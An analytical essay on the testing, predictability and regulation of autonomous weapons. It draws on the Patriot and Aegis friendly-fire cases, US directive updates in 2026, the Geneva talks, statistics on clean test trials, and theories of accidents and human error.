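After a weapon's first operational tests, the armed services must test any later change to it. Senior officials must review the weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but the size of a change does not reliably predict its effect. If Skeel's account of the Dhahran failure is right, an incomplete update caused it, and few people would have called that update a substantial change.

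The directive also calls for standards on collecting data once a weapon is in service. Investigators had no recordings from the Patriot batteries at Dhahran in 1991 or near Karbala in 2003, so this requirement could matter as much as the tests.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year afterwards. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, calls for standard testing methods within 120 days, and proposes an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

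In a letter, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. Gallego wrote that the existing directive ensures that weapons stay within a set area, that operators can stop them and that they resist manipulation, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

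The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without announcing it. Nobody outside the government can therefore say what the update changes.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Testing rules might then cover software like that on the Gettysburg, where the false identification arose before anyone fired. A House committee's defence bill and a Senate bill would both order an update to the rules, but the House version is less detailed and gives the Pentagon more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

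The Pentagon has sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons, some of which may be autonomous. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo signed on 28 September, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". But a review is often how people find out whether a change has created a new risk.

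Separate rules for code written with AI took effect on 8 September. They require humans to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such review might have caught the incomplete Patriot update, but it would help much less with a neural network.

### The Geneva talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but did not settle its legal status. The conference gave the group two more years, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. The experts are due to recommend a legal form for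 the instrument in 2028, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The United States has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons and that a new treaty would add nothing. That law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Using an autonomous weapon in a way that breaches these duties is therefore already illegal. The American directive follows this approach by requiring a legal review of every autonomous weapon that the military plans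 to buy or modify.

The main argument for a treaty is that commanders cannot carry out these duties if they cannot foresee what a weapon will do. The ICRC made this point in 2019. After the November conference, it again urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, Anews reported.

The argument for relying on existing law is fairly strong on what an attacker may not do. It is weaker on how to prove that a weapon complies, because humanitarian law does not specify how many tests a weapon must pass, and each government judges its own weapons using data it seldom publishes. A treaty could set a common standard, but if it banned "unpredictable" weapons without defining the word, each government would still decide for itself which weapons were banned.

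### What "predictable" could mean in law

The ICRC distinguishes a weapon's reliability, which depends on how often it fails, from its predictability, which is how well its user knows what it will do in particular circumstances. The ICRC also distinguishes knowing how a weapon works from knowing what will result from using it. A mine may explode every time something heavy enough presses on it, and its users may understand exactly why, but they do not know who will step on it or when.

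The first two weapons in the table are the ICRC's examples, assumed to be in good working order.

| Weapon | Works reliably | User knows how it works | User knows what it will hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that attacks radar transmitters | Yes | Yes | Only the type of target |
| Cluster shell with a high, known dud rate | No | Yes | Roughly |
| Trained detector in familiar conditions | Often | Only in part | Only the type of target |

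The presidential memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of conditions, including unintended ones. A mine could meet both definitions and still kill a child, because neither definition itself requires a weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants.

In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a spectrum, so weapons are not easy to sort into predictable and unpredictable ones. The scope of the ban would depend heavily on how governments interpreted "sufficiently".

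A rule that required the user to know exactly which object the weapon would attack, and when, would ban every autonomous weapon, even the guns that defend warships against missiles. A rule that only required experts to be able to explain how the weapon reaches its decisions would ban many neural networks but allow the mine. It would also allow the Patriot software that classified the Tornado as a missile, since its criteria were written down.

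A more workable test would be whether the user knows, within stated limits, how often the weapon will attack the wrong target and how much harm could follow. Blanchard and colleagues take a similar approach, adapting a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks. They define the magnitude of a risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. This magnitude depends on the hazard itself (such as the size of the warhead), who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and measures that reduce the danger, such as remote deactivation.

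Under these rules, the quality of the evidence behind an estimate also matters. Two weapons may each have an estimated false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one based on 50,000 varied trials and the other on a simulation that the weapon's manufacturer wrote. A legal test based only on the estimates would treat the two weapons alike.

On this approach, even a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if it could do almost no harm. Predictability alone does not make a weapon acceptable, either. A weapon known to mistake 2% of civilian cars for tanks is quite predictable on average, but using it in a busy town would be indefensible.

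Somebody must also decide how much risk to tolerate. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many interested parties to decide, but admit that it is hard to define a global community that could do this. Civilians in a war zone would probably have the least say, though they would bear much of the risk.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose that a treaty allowed at most one false engagement in every 10,000 encounters with objects that are not targets. If a weapon's true rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a false engagement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, testers can look for the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

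(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 300 such trials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. One failure during the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
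|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 450,000 | 1.35 million | 2.1 million |

The last row is the rate of friendly shootdowns per sortie that Patriot would have needed in 2003 to keep friendly aircraft to 1% of its engagements. Its actual rate was about one in 20,000. If the Army had flown 3,000 friendly aircraft past the batteries before the war, in the same conditions, there would have been an 86% chance of no shootdowns.

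A weapon that barely meets the limit will almost certainly fail a test this strict. Even a weapon with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half the treaty's limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a rate of about one in 134,000. Testers can allow a few failures, but then they need more trials to establish the same limit.

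At ten live trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. Testers can run software on recorded sensor data much faster, but recordings are seldom independent. Imagine 30,000 images from 100 flights, 300 from each. Images from one flight share the same light, terrain and often the same vehicles. If m is the number of images per flight and ρ the correlation between errors on the same flight, then

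effective number of trials ≈ total images / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 images provide about as much evidence as 970 independent trials. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of about one in 320, but not one in 10,000.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If all 30,000 took place in daylight, they set no limit on the failure rate at dusk. If 1% of a weapon's missions were at dusk and it failed in all of those, its overall failure rate would be at least 1%, 100 times the limit the trials seemed to prove. This case is extreme but not absurd, given how poorly the detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested performed in the dark.

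### Enemies who adapt and programs that change

The rule of three assumes that the weapon will meet each situation about as often in war as it did in the trials. An enemy will try to make that assumption false. A disguise that always defeats the software, but occurs by chance in only one encounter out of 100,000, has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30,000 trials. If the enemy discovers it and puts it on half of its tanks, the weapon will miss those tanks, even though the program has not changed and the trials were conducted honestly.

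An enemy may also want false engagements. Gallego warns in his letter that a foreign adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to trigger a friendly-fire incident, because the United States could then lose access to bases or the right to fly over a country.

The directive calls for testing against realistic countermeasures, which in practice means having people try to fool the weapon. This is worth doing because, like the marines in DARPA's trial, they may find in a week failures that random trials would miss for years. But if they fail to fool it, we can't calculate an upper bound on its error rate from that result, because it depends on how inventive they were and how long they tried.

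Updates also weaken the evidence, because the 30,000 trials apply to the version that testers used and, strictly, a new version needs its own. If the manufacturer issued an update every month, full retesting would take 360,000 trials a year. If testers instead ran 300 new trials on each version, those trials alone would rule out only a failure rate above 1%. Any stronger claim would require assuming that the update did not change the rest of the weapon's behaviour.

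That assumption is often true, but the risk builds up over many updates. If each update has an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in 50 updates is about 64%. The assumption is especially doubtful for trained software because of the side effects of retraining.

Engineers can recover some of the evidence from earlier trials by running the new version on recordings of them and examining every case where its output differs from the old version's. This works well for recognition but less well for a whole weapon, because if a drone turns left where the old version turned right, its sensors will capture scenes that nobody recorded.

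The armed services could skip the long trials and judge weapons mainly by how they perform in exercises and war. The Pentagon plans to move in this direction with Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Its leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

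Combat provides realistic conditions, but each false engagement may kill someone, and missed targets often leave no evidence. Short competitions also tend to reward luck. If 20 drones each attack the wrong object in 5% of trials, about seven of them will appear perfect after 20 trials each.

### The case for physical test ranges

Cummings argues that governments should build physical ranges for testing AI weapons, because simulation alone may never reveal some failures. In 33% of the San Francisco crashes of self-driving cars, the car responded poorly when another road user did something unexpected. The industry discovered this problem, which is separate from false detections, only after putting the cars on real roads.

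In 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car. The self-driving car braked but hit her, then failed to detect her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. A simulation could have included this sequence only if somebody had thought of it.

This evidence supports real-world experience more directly than it supports test ranges, because the designers of a range also choose the vehicles, routes and surprises. But a range has low sun, shadows, dust and worn-out sensors without anyone having to program them, so it should reveal some failures that a simulation misses, though fewer than a city or a war would.

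Cummings acknowledges that test ranges are expensive and suggests that governments and companies share the cost and the data. The US government has greatly reduced its AI testing workforce, according to Cummings, who therefore looks to the United Nations, NATO and other countries to develop detailed testing procedures. Cummings opposes a ban on AI in weapons because civilian products use the same technology. That is a good reason not to ban the technology itself, but a treaty could prohibit certain uses of it in weapons without affecting cars or aircraft.

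Physical trials of uncrewed boats can catch problems that software tests may miss. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes that in a recent US Navy test a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and that the Coast Guard had to rescue the tug's captain. Hehir is arguing for binding rules and does not explain the cause, so it is unclear whether the software, the radio link or a person was at fault. The failure was in control, not target selection, so it was neither a type I nor a type II error. But it involved another vessel nearby, which a test of the drone's software alone might well have left out.

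### Limits on area, duration and targets

Commanders can make the consequences of errors more predictable even if the errors stay just as hard to predict. The ICRC recommends limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, area and time of operation. These limits reduce the number of things the weapon can wrongly attack.

For example, a drone searches a strip 500 metres wide at 100 kilometres per hour, covering 50 square kilometres in an hour. The farmland has 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. Nobody is sure whether the software mistakes 0.1% or 10% of these vehicles for targets.

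| Mission | Civilian vehicles or boats examined | Wrong matches at 0.1% | Wrong matches at 10% | Wrong matches if the software fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour over farmland | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Six minutes over farmland | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| One hour over a patch of sea with two civilian boats | 2 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 2 |

The uncertainty about the software is the same on all three missions, but over the sea the worst result is two wrong matches. The number of munitions also limits false engagements. A drone with one warhead can make only one, however many vehicles its software misidentifies, while 50 such drones with the same fault could make 50.

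Short missions also keep the commander's information current, because people have less time to move into the area after the last reconnaissance. They limit errors that grow with time, such as the clock error at Dhahran, even when nobody knows the errors exist.

Restricting the types of target a weapon may attack protects civilians if they seldom own or stand near anything similar. The ICRC found in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons mostly attacked objects such as missiles and radars, often at sea or around military bases, and that crews usually switched on the autonomous mode only for limited periods. A rule against targeting people directly would not have protected the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia, because a propane tank at a petrol station is also an object, and people live and work around it.

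These limits work only if the weapon stays within them. A drone that has lost its satellite signal may not detect that it has left its area. The directive's requirement to break off or ask an operator does not specify how a weapon should break off. The ICRC warns that even an emergency stop can be dangerous, as when a self-driving car halts on a busy motorway.

Limits also cause missed engagements. A weapon restricted to a permitted area cannot attack an enemy tank one kilometre outside it. Air-defence crews also cannot choose where the enemy will aim its missiles. In 2003 the Patriot batteries had to defend places that thousands of friendly aircraft flew past, so a limit on area alone would have done little to protect those aircraft. Using automatic mode only during a missile attack would have reduced the danger to them, but the response to the first missile would have been slower.

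Narrow limits make testing easier too. If a weapon may operate only in daylight over open sea, its 30,000 trials need to represent only those conditions. A military that later wants to use it at dusk near a port will need new trials.

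## What the cases share and where they differ

In the first four incidents below, someone on the weapon's own side had noticed the problem before it caused the failure, whereas in the trials the testers mostly discovered the problem themselves.

| Case | Kind of error | Software cause | Who decided to fire | Known beforehand? | Units sharing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Type II | Clock error that grew with running time | Nobody, since the battery had no track | Yes, and a correction was on its way | Every battery with the old software, after about 20 hours |
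| Tornado, 2003 | Type I | Criteria for missiles too broad | Battery crew | Yes, from operational tests | Every battery with the same criteria |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Type I | False missile track, probably from radar interference | Software, after an officer readied the launchers | Yes, but not its cause | Batteries operating close together |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Type I, by people | Friendly replies late, missing or not matched to tracks | Captain | Yes, but not to the team on watch | Apparently many Navy ships |
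| Lavender, 2023–24 (the IDF disputes the account) | Type I, by people | Doubtful training labels, movable threshold | Officers | Yes, from the army's own sample | One system, which marked up to 37,000 people |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Unclear, possibly neither | Unknown | Software, in an attack that people planned | Unknown | Unknown |
| US Air Force test, 2021 | Not reported | Training data from a different viewing angle | Nobody | Apparently not | Every copy |
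| DARPA trial with marines | Type II | Training data showed people walking | Nobody | Apparently not | Every copy |
| Detectors in low light, 2026 | Type II | Darkness unlike the training images | Nobody | Only in general terms | Every copy |

These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they leave out the weapons that worked as intended. Prior knowledge of a fault also looks more useful in hindsight than it was at the time. A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the Navy had found a number of faults in the Aegis software that posed some risk to crews. Even someone who had a list of those faults before December 2024 might not have picked out the one that would matter.

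### Four questions about prediction

Predicting a weapon's errors means predicting how often they will happen, on which occasions, whom they will harm and what will follow. The frequency of errors is usually easier to predict for conventional munitions than for autonomous weapons, but the difference is much smaller for the other three questions.

Software error rates can change a lot from one day to the next, whereas a dud rate measured in tests seldom does, though it may be several times too low. The Air Force's program estimated its accuracy at 90% when it was about 25%, and detectors that found almost 90% of people in daylight found none in the dark. Even data from a whole war left Patriot's rate of friendly shootdowns uncertain by a factor of nearly 30.

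Very rare mechanical failures are also hard to forecast. In October 2025, the US Marine Corps fired live artillery over Interstate 5 in California. A shell in the first volley burst early and dropped shrapnel on two police vehicles, but nobody was hurt. *'One in a million' shrapnel rain fell on California highway* (Weber, 2026) reports that the shell's manufacturing tolerance was one defect in a million and that a 666-page investigation found "no definitive answer" to why it failed. Task & Purpose's *'One-in-a-million' malfunction caused Marine artillery round to explode over highway, report finds* reports that the fuze had only one earlier malfunction on record.

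If one shell in a million bursts early, the chance of at least one early burst among the 60 shells the Marines planned to fire was about one in 17,000. Either the Marines were extremely unlucky, as someone will be after enough exercises, or something raised the rate that day. Investigators listed guns too close together and stray electromagnetic energy as possible factors. The false missile tracks of 2003 probably had a similar origin.

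Nobody can tell which shell in a crate is a dud, but it is sometimes possible to predict when software will err. A program usually does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, so a fault recurs whenever its trigger does, as the clock error did in any Patriot battery that ran long enough. This kind of prediction is possible only once someone has found the trigger. Until then a software fault may give no warning, whereas an army can detect ageing explosive by firing a few samples.

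It is often possible to describe the likely victims of either kind of weapon in advance, though rarely to name them. A shell endangers people near its path, so California's governor closed Interstate 5 before the demonstration, and the shrapnel fell on a road without ordinary traffic. An autonomous weapon endangers people anywhere it searches if they or their vehicles resemble its targets. The Patriot software endangered aircraft that descended towards a battery without answering its IFF query. Pilots could have used that description to protect themselves, but armies have good reasons to keep target profiles secret. The victims of conventional munitions are easier to predict, except when the munitions become duds, which may kill whoever picks them up years later.

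An error's consequences depend largely on circumstances outside the weapon. The clock fault at Dhahran did no known harm until a Scud arrived. If Iraq had kept launching missiles after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force's ban on firing without permission could have led to more deaths than the error did. Conventional failures can also provoke reactions like this ban, and no failure rate, mechanical or otherwise, measures them.

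### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these normal accidents and attributed them to the combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to step in.

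Scharre illustrates the theory with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling did not work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its indicator light failed. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

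The F/A-18 shootdown fits this pattern. The jet would probably have landed safely if there had been no false track, if other batteries had not appeared to confirm it, or if the order had not been misunderstood. The Gettysburg case also fits, since lost IFF replies, a helicopter landing and a faulty radar on another aircraft all contributed.

Unexpected interactions do not explain the Dhahran failure well, because a single arithmetic fault that engineers already understood was enough to blind the battery. The detectors that failed in low light also did so without any unexpected interaction. Even the F/A-18 case had precursors, since crews had seen false missiles before the war.

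Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because a system that has run safely for 20 years may just not have had its accident yet. The theory is most useful as a warning that engineers can fix every known fault and still miss a combination of small failures, none of which looked dangerous alone. It also suggests that the timing of accidents will stay unpredictable, because combinations are much harder to foresee than single faults.

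### Whether training and culture can prevent accidents

Other researchers point to high-reliability organisations, which operate dangerous technology for long periods with very few accidents. Their examples include the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. According to *Machine Failing*, these researchers attribute this record to habits such as learning from failures, deferring to whoever has the most expertise, and shifting authority between headquarters and the front line as the situation requires.

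Several of the cases support them. The Patriot crew that saw 15 missiles on its screen held fire because it had learned to distrust the system. In its summary of the Gettysburg investigation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames training and teamwork. TWZ reports that the Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the shootdown.

But much of the research on these organisations concerns operations outside combat, such as routine flying, where safety did not have to compete with other aims. The Gettysburg was defending a nuclear aircraft carrier, the kind of ship whose safety record these researchers admire. Under attack, the Gettysburg's crew had to weigh the danger of hitting a friendly jet against that of letting a missile reach the carrier.

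Giving experienced operators more freedom can also lead to accidents. In 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain turned across the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. Partly because some of the navigation system's automatic functions were hard to understand, the captain had got used to running it in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards.

Training helps most when the crew can notice that the computer is wrong. At Dhahran the screen showed no Scud, so a clear instruction to restart the system would have helped much more than more training. Such an instruction is still an organisational remedy, but Dhahran supports the high-reliability view only if the organisation is taken to include the people who maintain the software.

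### Ding's case against the way armies buy software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both start too late, because they study what happens after soldiers receive a system, when many of the decisions that make it safe or dangerous were made years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that places 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the earliest stage of design.

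The Pentagon usually develops software using what engineers call the waterfall model, in which soldiers try the software only near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because displays confuse the people who use them, developers don't learn how soldiers will really operate the system, and testers find faults when they are already too expensive to fix.

The strongest of Ding's four cases is that of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. As on the Gettysburg, people decided to fire. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might.

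Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. During a battle, crew members had to work this out by comparing readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, had pressed for an indicator in the mid-1970s and recalled "literally screaming at my boss" about it. He also said the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA at a single meeting of a few hours.

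Another possible explanation for the mistake is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received the height of the American aircraft, which really was descending. Ding points out that designers could have foreseen this confusion and added an alert, even though it looks like the sort of freak coincidence that Perrow describes. The official report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis.

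Ding quotes Hawley's complaint that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. On the McCain, the contractor replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens, and the Navy did not consult its own specialists in how people use equipment. When the Navy surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

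Ding's fourth case went well. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a program from Kessel Run, an in-house software unit that developed programs through repeated trials with users. The evacuation required far more flights than the program was built to handle, and the program began to fail. Developers and users worked out fixes within 12 hours, and the airlift carried more than 120,000 people.

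This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs. It is weaker evidence that the waterfall model causes accidents, because the Pentagon bought most of its software that way, including software that worked. Showing that the method matters would require comparing the accident rates of similar weapons developed in different ways. All four cases are American, and Ding's only success covers 17 days of a scheduling program whose failures were less likely to kill anyone than a weapon's.

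Even so, Ding's argument explains the "known beforehand" column better than the competing arguments do. Before Dhahran, developers had misjudged how crews used their batteries, and nobody had corrected the criteria that endangered the Tornado. The argument should also apply to trained software, since soldiers could tell developers which sensor angles and seasons are missing from the data. Such feedback would help less against an enemy's new disguise, which neither soldiers nor developers have seen.

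Ding suggests that firms new to defence work may do better because they already develop software in short cycles. Shield AI, an American drone company, is a discouraging example. TimesLIVE's *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13bn Silicon Valley military startup* (2026) reports that its V-BAT drone crashed more than 50 times in 18 months and that several employees who raised safety concerns lost their jobs. The company says that it has a strong safety record and that mishaps are common for this type of drone. The crashes were not targeting errors, and there is no comparable figure for an older contractor's drones. But short development cycles will do little to improve safety if a company ignores what its staff and users report.

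### How the consequences can outrun the error

A weapon's first mistake may do much less harm than what follows it. Some of the ways this can happen have occurred in war, while others are inferences from trials, peacetime alarms and financial markets.

Repeated errors have occurred in war. In 1991, Patriot batteries fired about 71 interceptors at debris or false targets. On 2 March 2026, during an Iranian drone attack on Kuwait, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles at three American F-15s and hit them all, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. All six airmen ejected safely. US Central Command attributed the shootdowns only to Kuwaiti air defences, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), so the claim that one pilot was responsible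 rests on the Journal's sources.

An autonomous weapon could repeat a mistake for longer than a supervised one. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radar transmitters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy drone can search for over two and a half hours. If both had the same recognition fault, the Harpy would have more than 30 times as long to find a wrong target, though it could still hit only one. Scharre credits the Patriot crews of 2003 with preventing further shootdowns by regaining control after each one. The idea that one unsupervised weapon could make a long series of lethal mistakes is still an inference from how such weapons work.

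The idea that opposing systems could dangerously react to each other at machine speed is also an inference, drawn mainly from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, a leading index of US shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. CNNMoney (2010) reported that regulators had concluded that a large investor's automated selling program set off the crash. The program adjusted its sales to the volume of trading and ignored price and time, so a sale that would normally have taken hours was completed in 20 minutes. Other automated traders bought the contracts at first. A program that follows volume will sell faster when others trade more, even if they are only passing the same contracts back and forth.

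The cause is still disputed. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a London trader of manipulating the market with algorithms, and a senior regulator said this had helped create the conditions for the crash. If so, the crash also shows how someone can exploit the predictable behaviour of other people's software.

Opposing armies would have even less chance than trading firms to test their systems together, since each keeps its software secret. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre observes that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'". However, drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of munitions, so most armed clashes would develop more slowly than a market crash. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the nearest wartime case in the table, radars on the same side probably misled each other, and the interceptors launched before the crew could check the target's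 speed.

An enemy who finds a fault can exploit it. Marines did this in a DARPA trial, and Zaporizhzhia's defenders have tried it in war with plastic sheeting. No published account of the incidents in the table shows that an enemy successfully exploited a fault, though an army that did so would have good reason to keep it secret.

Accidents have looked like attacks in both war and peace. In 2003 the F-16 pilot mistook a friendly Patriot battery's radar lock for an Iraqi one. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack.

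No case in the table shows an autonomous weapon starting or widening a war. Scharre describes how one might do so without any recognition error. In a crisis, a government sends an armed drone to patrol near an opponent's forces, and the drone correctly identifies a military radar and destroys it before anyone has decided to begin fighting. The opponent would take this for a deliberate attack and might hear the explanation that software was responsible as an excuse.

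### Comparing weapons with soldiers

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law, argues that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do, because stress, anger and mental shortcuts badly distort soldiers' decisions in combat. Critics often compare these weapons with a soldier who sees clearly, stays calm and reasons well, but Heller replies that no such soldier exists.

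Heller cites many experiments. In one, simulated combat stress impaired the mental performance of US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than alcohol intoxication would have. In another, researchers made police officers anxious, and those officers wrongly shot at surrendering suspects almost one time in five, nearly twice as often as calmer officers. US military cadets were more likely to mistake tools for guns just after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

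Experience may not help much. In a simulation, naval air-defence officers paid too little attention to base rates and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. This is also a problem for the high-reliability researchers, who count on experienced operators to catch errors.

These studies strongly suggest that human judgement is a poor safety standard. They do not establish that software is better, because they did not test software in the same way. People also catch errors that a weapon alone would miss. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American crew was steering a missile by its camera towards the supposed position of a Serbian radar. About 12 seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple, so the crew steered the missile into an empty field.

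The usual response to Heller is that human errors are less correlated than software errors. Scharre argues that people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Copies of a program may all make the same mistake at once, so an army might prefer soldiers, whose mistakes would be more spread out, even if software made fewer mistakes on average.

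Scharre is probably right about the comparison, but human errors are far from independent. The biases Heller describes push many people in the same direction, and soldiers also share training, orders and rumours. After an ambush by men on motorcycles, a whole company may become too ready to shoot at motorcyclists. As with shells, even a slight correlation makes the total number of errors in a large force much harder to predict. Computers can strengthen the correlation by showing many people the same false information, as the Patriot displays did in 2003.

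Nobody can yet measure how large the difference is, because armies seldom record the data needed. Ukrainian soldiers sometimes jam their own side's drones, shoot them down or cut their control cables because they can't tell whose they are, but UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that it is unclear how many they destroy. CNA's figure for misidentification in Afghanistan is a share of civilian casualties. To turn it into an error rate, researchers would need to know how many civilians the soldiers encountered and correctly left alone.

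A fair comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons would need the number of times each encountered targets and non-targets, including encounters in which nobody fired. Missed targets would be the hardest to count. The comparison would also need the light, terrain and time pressure in each encounter, what was visible to the soldier or the weapon's sensors, and how long any mistake continued before someone stopped it.

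To study correlation without waiting for a war, researchers could show 200 soldiers and several recognition programs the same 1,000 recorded scenes, under time pressure, and score both kinds of error. Suppose the soldiers were wrong 5% of the time. If about ten of the 200 made a mistake on each scene, their errors would be close to independent. If all 200 were wrong about the same 50 scenes and right about the rest, they would be failing together, like identical copies of a program. The real result would almost certainly lie in between and show how much protection an army gets from having different people make the decisions.
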